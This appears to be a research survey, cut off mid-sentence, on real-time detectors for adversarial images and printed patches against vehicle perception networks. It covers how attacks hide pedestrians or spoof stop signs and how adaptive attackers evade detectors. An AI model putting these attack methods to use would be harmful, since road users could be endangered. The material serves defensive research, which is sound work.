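# Real-time detectors for digital and physical adversarial inputs to cyber-physical perception systems

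## What are these detectors meant to catch, and where do they sit in the machine?

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software reads sensors and moves something in response, such as a car that brakes for pedestrians, a delivery drone, or a warehouse robot. In many of these machines, a neural network turns camera images into a list of objects or the name of a traffic sign, and the rest of the software acts on that output. Researchers have known since 2013 that a person can alter an image so that such a network gives a wrong answer while a human notices nothing, or only a sticker. The altered image is called an adversarial input.

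An adversarial-input detector is an extra onboard component that flags attacked inputs while the machine is moving. Despite the similar name, it is separate from the object detector, the network that finds cars and people.

### From the lens to the brake

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles, traces a frame through four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the applications. Light from the scene passes through a lens and a colour filter onto an array of light-sensitive elements, and a circuit converts the readings into numbers, often line by line. The camera sends this raw frame down a cable to an image signal processor, which works out full colour for every pixel, lowers the number of bits per pixel, and may also denoise, crop or compress the frame. The frame reaches a neural network only after this processing.

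That network may be a classifier, which gives one label to an image, or an object detector, which draws boxes around objects and gives each box a label and a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into objects with a position and a speed. A planner uses these to pick a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. An error in a single frame may not affect steering or braking, because a tracker usually keeps an object for a few frames after its box disappears.

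A physical attack changes the scene before the camera records it. Examples include stickers on a sign, patterned clothing, markings on the road, projected images and a laser beam on a traffic light. A digital attack changes pixel values after capture, so the attacker needs access through the camera cable, the video network or the image-processing software. Vehicles that share camera data create another route for attack, because a car can do little to check pixels that another car captured. Some attacks target the sensor itself, for instance with sound that shakes a movable lens, and these are hard to classify as either physical or digital.

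Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, built a digital attack for the kind of Ethernet camera link used in their test car, a Kia Niro. The attacker, who has already taken over another control unit on the network, inserts a picture of a stop sign or a red light into the video on its way to the driver-assistance computer. The altered part can cover less than a tenth of the frame, but it has to persist because stopping a car takes about 2.5 seconds. They argue that more cameras would not necessarily help, because driver-assistance software tends to act on one confident sensor for safety. They used an object detector to stand in for the car's response and did not brake a real car this way.

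In this case the object detector is correct, because the pixels do show a stop sign. A detector that looks for symptoms of a misled network would find none, so Peri and Wool check frame numbers, timestamps and sudden changes in the picture instead. Their detectors sit on the video network, in front of the driving computer or in parallel with it. Many detectors of adversarial images sit further along, beside the perception network, because they need its output or internal activations.

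### How an attack produces an error

A classifier first computes a raw score $z_c$ for each class $c$. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$g_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 for "stop", "yield" and "speed limit" become roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. These look like probabilities, but a low top value is not a reliable warning sign. Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Real-Time Detectors for Digital and Physical Adversarial Inputs to Perception Systems* that networks often misclassify adversarial images with high confidence. Object detectors are an even easier target. They discard any box whose confidence falls below a threshold, typically around 0.5, so an attacker can hide a pedestrian just by pushing the score below that threshold.

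An attacked image can be written as $x^* = x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original and $\delta$ the change. Three digital attacks recur in the evidence on detectors, each with a different way of finding $\delta$. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) uses the network's gradient to determine whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then moves every pixel once by a small fixed amount in that direction. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) repeats this step many times, trimming the total change back inside a set limit after each one. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that still yields a wrong label. Kantaros and colleagues found that these attacks reduce accuracy more readily on larger images, which they attribute to the attacker having more pixels to search over.

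The starting point for physical attacks is often RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations). It changes only the surface of a road sign, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and searches for a pattern that works on average over many photographs of the sign at different distances, angles and light levels. The result is a few black and white stickers. An adversarial patch is a printed or pasted region designed to make a network err wherever it appears, such as on a shirt or the back of a truck.

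A digital attack typically changes the whole image but keeps each change too small to notice, while a patch can change its own area by any amount but must leave the rest alone. As *SpaNN* (2025) stresses, a patch also needs no access to the image data inside the machine. It can fail, however, once it is printed and captured by a sensor. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual failures to patterns optimised for a fixed viewpoint and clean input, which the change of angle, the lighting and the printing then distort.

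Kantaros and colleagues put RP2 stickers on American road signs, photographed them with a phone, and ran the pictures through a sign classifier. Its accuracy on stop signs fell from 78% to 36%. The stickers were meant to make the classifier label stop signs as "speed limit 35", but that happened in only 3.7% of the pictures, while 37% were labeled "speed limit 55". Small changes in the stickers' size and position affected the result. Printed stickers apparently cause some error much more reliably than the specific error the attacker wants, though any misclassified stop sign can be dangerous.

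### Printed attacks on recent object detectors

A few years ago, it was reasonable to ask whether printed adversarial patches worked at all. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) tested them in a desert scene against object detectors for aerial and satellite images, found them entirely ineffective, and concluded that the real-world threat might be overstated.

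Newer street-level results suggest the opposite. *AdvReal* (2025) reports that its printed patches had an average success rate of 70% in physical tests against YOLOv12, a 2025 object detector, compared with about 20% for two earlier attacks. At 4 metres, the rate exceeded 90% both head-on and from an oblique view.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, measured how long a patch can hide a person from an object detector, which a success rate does not show. They taped an A4 sheet to a pedestrian's chest and drove towards the person at about 7 km/h with a phone filming from inside the car. The detector reliably found the person holding blank paper, but with the patch it missed the person for 69 consecutive frames, or 2.3 seconds, over roughly the last 4 metres. Three older patches in the same set-up hid the person for between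 5 and 12 frames. The pedestrian stood still and faced the camera, and the detector was YOLOv4-tiny, a small and rather old model, so the test is better evidence that the attack is feasible than of how much risk it poses.

Cao and colleagues also criticize the usual success rates, which count a person as hidden whenever no predicted box overlaps the true one by at least half. A car would still brake for a box around the person's upper body, so their own measure counts a person as hidden only if no box touches that person at all. On the object detector YOLOv3, this cut the score of T-SEA, the strongest of the older patches on that detector, from 52% to 36%. The other older patches scored up to eight points higher under the new measure than under the usual one, presumably because it scores whole images and counts an image as a success if even one person is hidden.

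Changes in distance and light also make physical attacks less reliable. In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern for a stop sign that stays harmless until someone shines a coloured torch on it, and filmed it from a ground robot moving at 18 km/h. The object detectors missed the sign in 75% to 88% of cases at distances from 3 to 15 metres. The same sign produced every intended effect, including staying harmless without the torch, in only 37% to 49% of cases, compared with 72% to 86% on digital images. They suspect the drop occurred because the real torch colour didn't match the simulated one. *VFACamou* (2026) filmed printed textures outdoors across changing poses, views and distances and reports that they remained effective, though *AdvScene* (2026) describes the evaluation of physical attacks as limited. That seems right, because most of these tests involve one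 person or one sign on a quiet road.

### Flagging an attack, hardening the network, cleaning the image

A designer can defend against such attacks without a detector. Robust training (also called adversarial training) adds attacked examples to the network's training data so that the network learns to label them correctly. Image cleaning passes every frame through a filter, such as compression or smoothing, to try to destroy the attack before the frame reaches the network.

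Both have drawbacks, and neither is very reliable against printed attacks. Cleaning runs on every frame, so it loses some accuracy on the unattacked ones, which are nearly all of them. Jiang and colleagues tried several cleaning methods and adversarial training against their sign in what they call simple experiments, and the attack's success on the object detector YOLOv5 dropped by between 0 and 23%. Cleaning can also make detection worse. Cao and colleagues tested PAD, a method that locates a patch and paints it black, on the KITTI driving images. At least one pedestrian vanished completely in 38% of the attacked images before cleaning and in 51% afterwards. PAD missed many small patches and sometimes blacked out buildings instead.

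A detector adds an alarm without changing the image or the network. Accuracy on clean frames therefore stays the same, but the machine still has no correct answer for the attacked frame, and somebody has to decide what the machine does when the alarm sounds. Kantaros and colleagues describe detection and robust training as complementary.

### Keeping score

Suppose a detector gives each frame a suspicion score. Four attacked frames score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. Five clean frames score 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the alarm threshold at 0.45, the detector flags three of the four attacked frames (a true positive rate of 75%) and one of the five clean frames (a false positive rate of 20%). Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four attacked frames but raises the false positive rate to 40%.

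The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a random attacked frame scores higher than a random clean one. Here the attacked frame scores higher in 18 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUC is 90%. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

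A detector with an AUC of about 90% can still raise frequent false alarms on the road. On photographs of signs with stickers, one detector with an AUC of 89% caught 80% of the attacked images at its chosen threshold and flagged 19% of the clean ones. With a camera running at 30 frames per second, that rate would mean five or six false alarms a second whenever an ordinary sign is in view. Scores also depend on which images count as attacked. In their tests on digital attacks, Kantaros and colleagues included failed attacks and misclassified clean images among the positives, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those of a study that counts only successful attacks.

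A detector's speed has two measures. Runtime per frame is the computing time for one image. Detection delay is the time from the first attacked frame to the alarm, including the runtime and any wait for further frames. For example, a detector might take 20 milliseconds per frame and sound the alarm only after three suspicious frames in a row (its window). At 30 frames per second, the third frame arrives 67 milliseconds after the first, so the delay is 87 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.2 metres in that time.

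### Why one detector struggles with both families

The 89% figure comes from VisionGuard, a detector by Kantaros and colleagues. I date it to 2021, the year of its conference version; a 2024 detector with the same name is unrelated. VisionGuard compares the softmax output for an image with the output for a slightly altered copy and raises an alarm if they differ a lot. Kantaros and colleagues tested it on both families, so it illustrates the difficulty rather well.

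Using mild JPEG compression as the alteration gave AUCs from 86% to nearly 100% against digital attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Against stickers on signs, the same compression gave 66%, while brightening the image gave 89%. This is probably because compression removes the faint pixel-level texture that makes up a digital attack but leaves a black sticker visible, whereas brightening fades the sticker. The gap was narrower for a second sign classifier (86% against 98%), so the mismatch is a matter of degree. Rotating the image by five degrees showed the opposite pattern to compression, with a tolerable 78% on stickers but results so poor on digital attacks that Kantaros and colleagues left the figures out.

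A designer can run both alterations on every frame, but this requires another pass through the network and adds false alarms. Two checks that each flag 5% of clean frames may together flag as many as 10%. Detectors that search the image for a patch can miss a change spread thinly over the whole frame, because they look for a compact region with unusual activations or statistics. *The Unseen Adversaries* (April 2026) presents a classifier that covers both patches and natural noise, and leaves adversarial pixel changes to future work.

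### What the attacker knows

Every score above depends on what the attacker is assumed to know, and two kinds of knowledge matter. One is knowledge of the perception network. A white-box attacker has the network's design and parameters, while a black-box attacker has neither and commonly develops the attack on a substitute network, hoping it will also work on the target. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, assume a black-box attacker who can observe only the final output.

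Attackers also differ in what they know about the detector. An unaware attacker designs the attack against the perception network alone, while an adaptive attacker also knows the detector and designs the attack to get past both. Kantaros and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector. They argue that outsiders can rarely obtain complete information about the system, and that an attacker trying to fool a moving car must compute each change as the frames arrive. On their server processor, FGSM took 0.17 seconds per ImageNet image, PGD 8.5 seconds and Carlini-Wagner 16 seconds, and an attack that also has to get past a detector would take longer. Peri and Wool similarly assume that the attacker can paste prepared material into the video but cannot capture, alter and pass on the current frame in time.

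The argument that attackers lack time has some force for digital attacks, although a graphics processor would reduce those numbers considerably. It has no force for printed attacks, because the attacker can spend a week computing a sticker to fool both the classifier and the detector before placing it on the sign. The remaining defence is to keep the detector secret, which is weak protection for a component that a manufacturer installs in thousands of identical cars. Even on the video network, where time is limited, Peri and Wool found that slightly more sophisticated attackers evaded their passive detectors quite easily.

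## How does comparing an image with an altered copy expose an attack?

A well-trained classifier normally gives almost the same output for a photograph of a stop sign and a mildly compressed copy. Its output for an adversarial image is often less stable, because the attacker has tuned the pixels to push the classifier towards a wrong label, and a small further change can undo the tuning. A transformation check runs the classifier on the image and on an altered copy, and raises an alarm if the two outputs are far apart, without needing the correct label.

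### The four steps of VisionGuard (2021)

VisionGuard (Kantaros et al., 2021) runs the classifier on an incoming image $x$ to get the softmax output $g(x)$, which has one number per class. It then applies a transformation $t$ that should leave the true label unchanged, such as compression or brightening, and runs the classifier on the altered copy to get $g(t(x))$. The detector measures how far apart the two outputs are and compares this distance with a threshold $\tau$.

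The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for two softmax outputs $p$ and $q$ is

$$D(p, q) = \sum_c p_c \ln \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

It is zero when the outputs are identical and grows as they move apart. The order matters, because the first output supplies the weights. Kantaros and colleagues compute the divergence in both orders and keep the smaller value:

$$J = \min\big(D(g(x), g(t(x))),\; D(g(t(x)), g(x))\big)$$

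The detector raises an alarm if $J \geq \tau$.

With three classes and $\tau = 0.43$, the value they chose for one of their sign classifiers, an image might give (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and its brightened copy (0.30, 0.65, 0.05). In the first order, the three terms are about 0.99, −0.17 and −0.02, and sum to 0.80. The reverse order gives 1.08. The smaller value, 0.80, is above the threshold, so the detector flags the image. If a second image gives (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) and its copy gives (0.90, 0.06, 0.04), both orders come to about 0.02, so the image passes.

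The detector can raise an alarm even when the top label stays the same. With two classes, a change in class probabilities from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.55, 0.45) scores 0.54, which is enough for an alarm.

To choose $\tau$, Kantaros and colleagues attack a set of clean images, draw the ROC curve, and pick the threshold whose point is closest to the corner with a 100% true positive rate and no false positives. This gives the rates of missed attacks and false alarms equal weight. That seems questionable for a car, which may process millions of clean frames for every attacked one.

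### Feature squeezing and a later refinement

The idea comes from *Feature Squeezing*, in which Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argued that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs and that attackers can exploit the surplus. Their method removes some of this detail by reducing the number of brightness levels a pixel can take, or by smoothing the image, for instance by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

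The effect is easiest to see on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Xu and colleagues turned every pixel fully black or fully white, with the cutoff at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting a pixel by 0.3 then has no effect if the pixel started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Some attacks change only a few pixels, but by a large amount, and the rounding doesn't remove these changes. Median smoothing works better against them because an isolated odd pixel is rarely the median of its neighbourhood.

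Their score is simpler than a divergence, and adds up the absolute differences between the two softmax outputs, so it runs from 0 to 2. The flagged image in the example above would score 1.20 and the other 0.10. When they use several squeezers (their word for the alterations), they keep the highest score. They set the threshold using only clean images, so that no more than 5% of those images score above it.

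An altered copy can expose an attack even when the alteration doesn't restore the correct label, because detection only requires the model's output to change. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) describes JPEG compression and rescaling as only partly removing adversarial changes. Xu and colleagues tested a mild reduction in colour depth on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Against one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, it restored the correct label for only 40% of the images, but detected 81% of the successful attacks.

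Xu and colleagues' best combinations of squeezers caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, with false positive rates of 4%, 5% and 8%. Surprisingly, the combined detector did poorly on FGSM, the oldest and simplest attack in the set. It caught 21% of successful FGSM images on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet, but more than 90% of Carlini-Wagner images on both. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM makes larger changes than the newer attacks and that their squeezers are better suited to small ones.

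Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *VisionGuard*, presented a first version of their detector with the same four steps but with compression as the only alteration. Nesti, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples by Input Transformations, Defense Perturbations, and Voting*, kept that structure but used the larger of the two divergences, which separated attacked from clean images significantly better in all their experiments. Their explanation is that the two divergences differ more for adversarial images than for ordinary ones, so using the smaller one loses part of the signal. In the earlier examples, using the larger value raises the score for the drop from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.55, 0.45) from 0.54 to 1.39, while the clean image's score stays at about 0.02.

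*Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) mentions this improvement but keeps the smaller value for consistency with the original. The published results for VisionGuard (2021) may therefore understate what the method can do.

### Digital attacks: MagNet and kernel density as rivals

Kantaros and colleagues compared their detector with two others on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using JPEG compression at quality 92 throughout. JPEG divides an image into small blocks, represents each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off mainly the fine patterns.

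MagNet also compares the classifier's outputs for two versions of an image, but the second version comes from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild clean images. The kernel density detector uses only the original image. It stores the output of the classifier's last hidden layer for every training image and measures how densely those outputs surround the new image's output. Low density suggests an attack.

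The table gives the AUCs at the highest setting tested for each attack. The JSMA attack changes an image's most influential pixels one pair at a time.

| Images and attack | VisionGuard (2021) | MagNet | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 57% | 52% | 92% |
| MNIST, PGD | 80% | 77% | 86% |
| MNIST, JSMA | 92% | 86% | 86% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 95% | 96% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 77% | 86% | 90% |
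| CIFAR-10, PGD | 89% | 93% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 85% | 89% | 87% |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 99.8% | no result | 47% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 98% | no result | 48% |
| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 86% | no result | 47% |

The results at the highest attack strengths slightly understate how well VisionGuard (2021) performs. Across all 13 combinations of attack and strength, it came first in eight on MNIST but in none on CIFAR-10. Kantaros and colleagues describe the three detectors as comparable on CIFAR-10 except against FGSM. That description is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with their general claim that VisionGuard outperforms existing defences.

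That claim rests mostly on ImageNet, where VisionGuard (2021) had little competition. Training of a MagNet autoencoder was abandoned after two weeks, and the kernel density detector took about 36 hours to extract its stored points and then did no better than chance. VisionGuard needs neither training nor stored data, which is an advantage for a machine that will encounter scenes nobody has photographed in advance, but this isn't evidence that it would outperform a successfully trained MagNet.

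The kernel density results also call for some caution. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and found that many missed attacks even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence. Kantaros and colleagues acknowledge that kernel density performed poorly in that study on CIFAR-10, where it came out ahead in most cases in their own tests. A rival detector's score evidently depends a good deal on who sets up the detector and on the exact attack.

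The FGSM scores on MNIST are low partly because failed attacks were counted as positives, and failed attacks are hard to detect. Xu and colleagues' detector flagged only 20% to 25% of them. This can't be the whole explanation, because stronger FGSM attacks fool the network more often, yet the AUC on MNIST fell from 76% at a moderate strength to 57% at the highest. Another likely reason is that large changes survive mild compression. On ImageNet, though, the AUC against FGSM rose with the size of the change, from 90% to almost 100%, and it is unclear why the two datasets differ.

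The strength of the compression also affects detection. In all ten ImageNet tests, quality 92 worked better than heavier compression at quality 75 or lighter compression at 98, presumably because heavy compression disturbs clean images too and light compression leaves too much of the attack in place.

Nesti and colleagues independently tested the 2020 version, which makes the same compression check, on a different ImageNet classifier. It caught more than 99% of the images from two standard digital attacks, at false positive rates of 6% and 8%. They then built attacked images that keep their wrong label when shifted, blurred or given added noise. They did not design these images with compression in mind, but the detector caught only 4% of them and flagged 15% of clean images. They suspect that robustness to one alteration carries over to others, though they had not established why. This is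 a serious weakness, because an attacker could get past the check without knowing that it uses compression.

### Stickers on road signs

For physical attacks, Kantaros and colleagues made a dataset, AdvNet, from the phone photographs of stickered signs described earlier. It has 2,645 clean and 4,007 attacked images of American stop, yield and "speed limit 35" signs, taken at various distances and angles and in different lighting. They tested LISA-CNN, a classifier for American signs, and GTSRB-CNN, one for German signs. Both take images of only 32 by 32 pixels. They tested GTSRB-CNN only on the stop signs because they had no German signs to put stickers on.

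The stickers raised LISA-CNN's error rate from 17% on clean images to 68% on attacked ones, and GTSRB-CNN's from 18% to 79%. LISA-CNN rarely gave attacked stop signs the attacker's chosen label, but it gave that label to nearly half of the attacked yield and speed-limit signs. GTSRB-CNN labeled 45% of the attacked stop signs as pedestrian crossings and none as speed limits.

With strong brightening, VisionGuard (2021) reached AUCs of 89.43% for LISA-CNN and 97.81% for GTSRB-CNN. The kernel density detector reached only 81.56% for LISA-CNN, even though it was trained on 80% of the AdvNet images. At its chosen threshold, VisionGuard missed 20% of the attacked images for LISA-CNN, but some of those were probably harmless, because attacked images count as positives even when LISA-CNN still labels them correctly.

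Kantaros and colleagues also used frames from an earlier drive-by test by the creators of the RP2 attack. In that test, a phone in a car moving at up to 20 mph filmed a stop sign from about 75 metres away until the car passed it. The sign was filmed clean, with stickers, and covered by a printed poster of an attacked sign. LISA-CNN classified every tenth frame, labelling all the clean ones correctly and 95% of the attacked ones wrongly. The detector separated the two groups perfectly.

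This is encouraging, but the test had just 33 clean and 42 attacked images. Zero false alarms in 33 independent images would be compatible with an actual false positive rate of almost 9%, and neighbouring frames of one video are far from independent. The test was also easy because the network was right about every clean frame, whereas on AdvNet it was often wrong before anyone added a sticker. Kernel density scored 99.63% on the same frames, so the test hardly distinguishes the two methods.

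### Why compression misses stickers

The AUC of VisionGuard (2021) on stickers depends heavily on the alteration:

| Alteration | LISA-CNN, AdvNet | GTSRB-CNN, AdvNet | LISA-CNN, drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightening, strongest setting | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| Brightening, weakest setting | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| Rotation by 5 degrees | 78% | 91% | 92% |
| Rotation by 20 degrees | 71% | 93% | 100% |
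| JPEG compression, quality 92 | 66% | 86% | 77% |
| Zooming out to 28 by 28 pixels | 51% | 33% | not tested |

The compression that worked very well on ImageNet reaches only 66.37% on sticker attacks against LISA-CNN, probably because it removes faint texture but leaves a large, solid sticker in place. Brightening the copy fades a black sticker, and the detector did better on both networks as the copy got brighter.

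Nesti and colleagues found nearly the opposite for digital attacks. Brightness was one of the weaker of the ten alterations they tried on ImageNet, along with contrast, colour depth and rotation. Shifting, scaling, shearing, mirroring and adding noise worked consistently well. Some of these would be poor choices for road signs, since mirroring a "turn right" sign makes it a "turn left" sign.

Zooming out exposed attacks less reliably than brightening, even though Kantaros and colleagues suggest that it may weaken physical attacks, presumably because the stickers shrink. When they shrank the sign from 32 to 28 pixels across, the detector was no better than guessing on LISA-CNN and considerably worse on GTSRB-CNN, where an AUC of 33% means that the clean images usually changed more than the attacked ones. The networks may have been reacting to the black border they added around the shrunken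 sign. Some other zoom settings did better, but even the best AUCs were only 68% on LISA-CNN and 83% on GTSRB-CNN, lower than those for the weakest brightening.

The explanation for brightening is also incomplete. RP2 uses white stickers as well as black ones, and brightening leaves a white sticker white. An attack made mostly of light stickers might therefore evade detection more often, which would be easy to test.

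### Is the method "attack-agnostic"?

Kantaros and colleagues called the 2020 version of their detector attack-agnostic, meaning that it works without knowledge of the attack, although they tested it only on digital attacks. They kept the term for the 2021 version and added brightening and rotation, because compression was poor at detecting sticker attacks.

The term is fair in a narrow sense, because the detector doesn't learn from examples of attacks and a single compression setting works reasonably well against several digital ones. But a designer has to know whether to expect a digital attack or a sticker before choosing the alteration. The threshold also comes from attacked images. Kaur and colleagues used 0.43 for LISA-CNN, 0.78 for GTSRB-CNN and 3.6 in a test on ImageNet. Setting the threshold from clean images alone, as in feature squeezing, would fit the term better.

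A system that ran both checks on every frame wouldn't need to know the attack in advance, but its false positive rate on LISA-CNN would be at least 19%, the rate of the brightening check alone. A designer could raise both thresholds to lower that rate, but the system would then miss more attacks.

Xu and colleagues found that combining three squeezers raised overall detection on ImageNet to 86%, from 82% with the best single one. The combination needed a higher threshold to limit false alarms, and detection of one Carlini-Wagner variant fell to 91%, from 96% with the squeezer best suited to it. The false positive rate was still 8% instead of the intended 5%. That trade-off is tolerable, but all of those attacks were digital. Kantaros and colleagues report compression and brightening separately, so the loss of accuracy from covering both digital and physical attacks with one detector remains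 unmeasured.

Newer attacks weaken the claim further, because some of them have no fragile pattern to disturb. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents DiffSign, an attack that uses an image generator to give a sign a misleading but natural look and is designed to keep working after many image transformations. One defence it was tested against, ContraNet, compares the input with a synthetic image generated to match the classifier's label. ContraNet caught the attacked signs without text but missed those with text, which is a problem because stop signs and speed limit signs carry text. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a similar limit in most transformation-based detectors, which measure a few kinds of instability but do not check whether the content makes sense, and so are weak against changes that fit the scene.

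### Dust on the lens

Kantaros and colleagues also claim that VisionGuard (2021) will not raise false alarms because of random noise, "e.g., dust in the camera lens". To test this, they added Gaussian noise to clean images, shifting each pixel by its own small random amount, and checked whether the detector's score could distinguish the noisy images from the originals. It could not, with AUCs of 54% on MNIST, 55% on CIFAR-10 and 45% on ImageNet, where 50% is chance.

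This supports a claim about faint sensor noise, but not about dust. Dust produces soft, dark blotches that cover many neighbouring pixels and stay in the same place from frame to frame, so it resembles a sticker more than noise. The noise was also mild, reducing the classifiers' accuracy by about 1%, and the test left out any image that the noise caused a classifier to get wrong. Those images are the most likely to set off an alarm. The experiment was also done for the compression check, not the brightening check that a designer would use against stickers.

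AdvNet is better evidence of how the detector handles harmless disturbances, because its clean photographs vary in light, angle, distance and background. With LISA-CNN, the brightening check wrongly flagged 19% of them. Ordinary viewing conditions can evidently trigger the detector, and glare or a faded sign might well do so too.

### Mahalanobis distance and entropy filtering

Kaur and colleagues compared VisionGuard (2021) with two more detectors, neither of which had been designed for stickers. The Mahalanobis detector works on the network's internal activations. For each layer $\ell$ and class $c$, it stores the average activation $\mu_{\ell,c}$ over the training images, along with a matrix $\Sigma_\ell$ that describes how activations in that layer usually vary. It then measures how far a new image's activation $f_\ell(x)$ lies from each class average:

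$$d_{\ell,c}(x) = (f_\ell(x) - \mu_{\ell,c})^{\top}\, \Sigma_\ell^{-1}\, (f_\ell(x) - \mu_{\ell,c})$$

The inverse matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean images vary little. The detector shifts the image slightly towards its nearest class, measures the distance again, and combines the results from all layers into one score. It treats an image far from every class as suspicious.

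The entropy-filter detector is another transformation check, but it adapts the alteration to each image. It computes the entropy of the pixel values, which is high when an image uses many brightness levels about equally often, and uses the result to set how coarsely it rounds those values. If the rounded image still has high entropy, the detector also smooths it. It raises an alarm only if the classifier's top label changes, so it would miss the earlier drop from 0.99 to 0.55.

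On AdvNet with LISA-CNN, the Mahalanobis detector wrongly flagged about 45% of clean images when set to catch 80% of the attacked ones, compared with 19% for VisionGuard (2021). Kaur and colleagues considered 45% too many and chose a stricter threshold, at which the detector flagged 8% of clean images but caught only half of the attacks.

They then filmed new videos, each about 12 seconds long, while moving towards a clean or stickered sign from roughly 15 metres away. The table shows the share of single frames that each detector judged correctly, averaged over the videos. For clean signs, subtracting this share from 100% gives the false positive rate.

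| Network and sign | VisionGuard (2021) | Mahalanobis | Entropy filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN, clean stop | 87% | 97% | 87% |
| LISA-CNN, attacked stop | 97% | 84% | 93% |
| LISA-CNN, clean speed limit | 85% | 72% | 48% |
| LISA-CNN, attacked speed limit | 96% | 82% | 34% |
| LISA-CNN, clean yield | 93% | 62% | 96% |
| LISA-CNN, attacked yield | 86% | 34% | 69% |
| GTSRB-CNN, clean stop | 86% | 74% | 91% |
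| GTSRB-CNN, attacked stop | 77% | 49% | 86% |

VisionGuard (2021) is the most consistent of the three detectors, as Kaur and colleagues conclude. The other two do well on some signs and fail badly on others. The Mahalanobis detector recognised only a third of the attacked yield signs, possibly because stickers break its assumption that activations follow a bell curve. The entropy filter was right less than half the time on both clean and attacked speed-limit signs, but it was the best detector on the GTSRB-CNN network.

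A threshold that works well on one dataset can also do much worse on another. For GTSRB-CNN, Kaur and colleagues chose a threshold that gave VisionGuard (2021) a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 4% on AdvNet. On the new videos, the same threshold gave 77% and 14%. For LISA-CNN, the rates improved. GTSRB-CNN therefore had the worse detector on video despite its much better AUC on AdvNet, although the same team had prepared the signs in the same way. At 30 frames per second, a false positive rate of 14% means about four false alarms a second, unless the machine combines several frames before it reacts.

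### A first test on patches

AdvNet's stickers are on the sign itself, but an adversarial patch can work from elsewhere in the scene. Kaur and colleagues test this separately in an appendix. They pasted a patch designed to make ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, label images as a toaster at random positions in ImageNet photographs.

VisionGuard (2021) reached an AUC of 93.5% with strong brightening and 90.2% with the weakest setting, compared with 84.5% for the Mahalanobis detector. In one configuration, VisionGuard caught 90% of the patched images and flagged 14.8% of the clean ones. The Mahalanobis detector caught 80% and flagged 24.9%, while the entropy filter caught 97% but flagged almost a third of the clean images. On three other ImageNet classifiers, VisionGuard's AUC ranged from 85% to 96%.

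Brightening thus seems to help against more than black stickers, though fading explains its effect on a colourful patch less well. Perhaps strong brightening pushes many of the patch's colours to their maximum and destroys the pattern. However, Kaur and colleagues pasted the patch into the image files, so it never went through a printer, a lens or changing light. The networks were also classifiers that give one label to a whole image, whereas a car depends on an object detector. A patch that hides a pedestrian from an object detector may leave no wrong label to compare.

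## Can a detector find the printed patch itself?

A patch that hides a pedestrian may leave nothing odd in the object detector's output, but the patch is still in the image. It is compact and usually looks out of place, so a detector can search for it directly. Researchers have tried four approaches: training a network to recognise patches, writing a rule for what patches look like, looking for unusual activity inside the perception network, and modelling clean images so that anything the model cannot reproduce stands out.

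Most of these methods raise an alarm, then paint over the suspected patch and run the object detector again so that it may find the hidden person. Their developers therefore mostly report how well the object detector works afterwards, measured by average precision (AP). With a high confidence threshold, an object detector draws few wrong boxes but misses people. With a lower threshold, it finds more people but draws more wrong boxes. AP averages the share of correct boxes over these thresholds. It is 100% if the object detector finds every person without drawing a wrong box, and 0% if it finds nobody. A box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

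### Training a network to outline patches

In *Segment and Complete* (2021), Liu, Levine and colleagues trained a network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. Their method, SAC, uses a U-Net to estimate the probability that each pixel in an image is part of a patch. They first trained the U-Net on 55,000 images with patches optimised against an object detector. They then trained it on patches designed to fool the U-Net itself, so that it would learn to mark anything patch-like.

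The pixels above 0.5 form a rough outline, which may have gaps. SAC fills it in by assuming that the patch is a square with sides of $s$ pixels. If $\hat{M}$ is the rough outline, SAC covers every $s \times s$ square $S$ for which

$$\frac{d(\hat{M}, S)}{s^2} \leq \gamma$$

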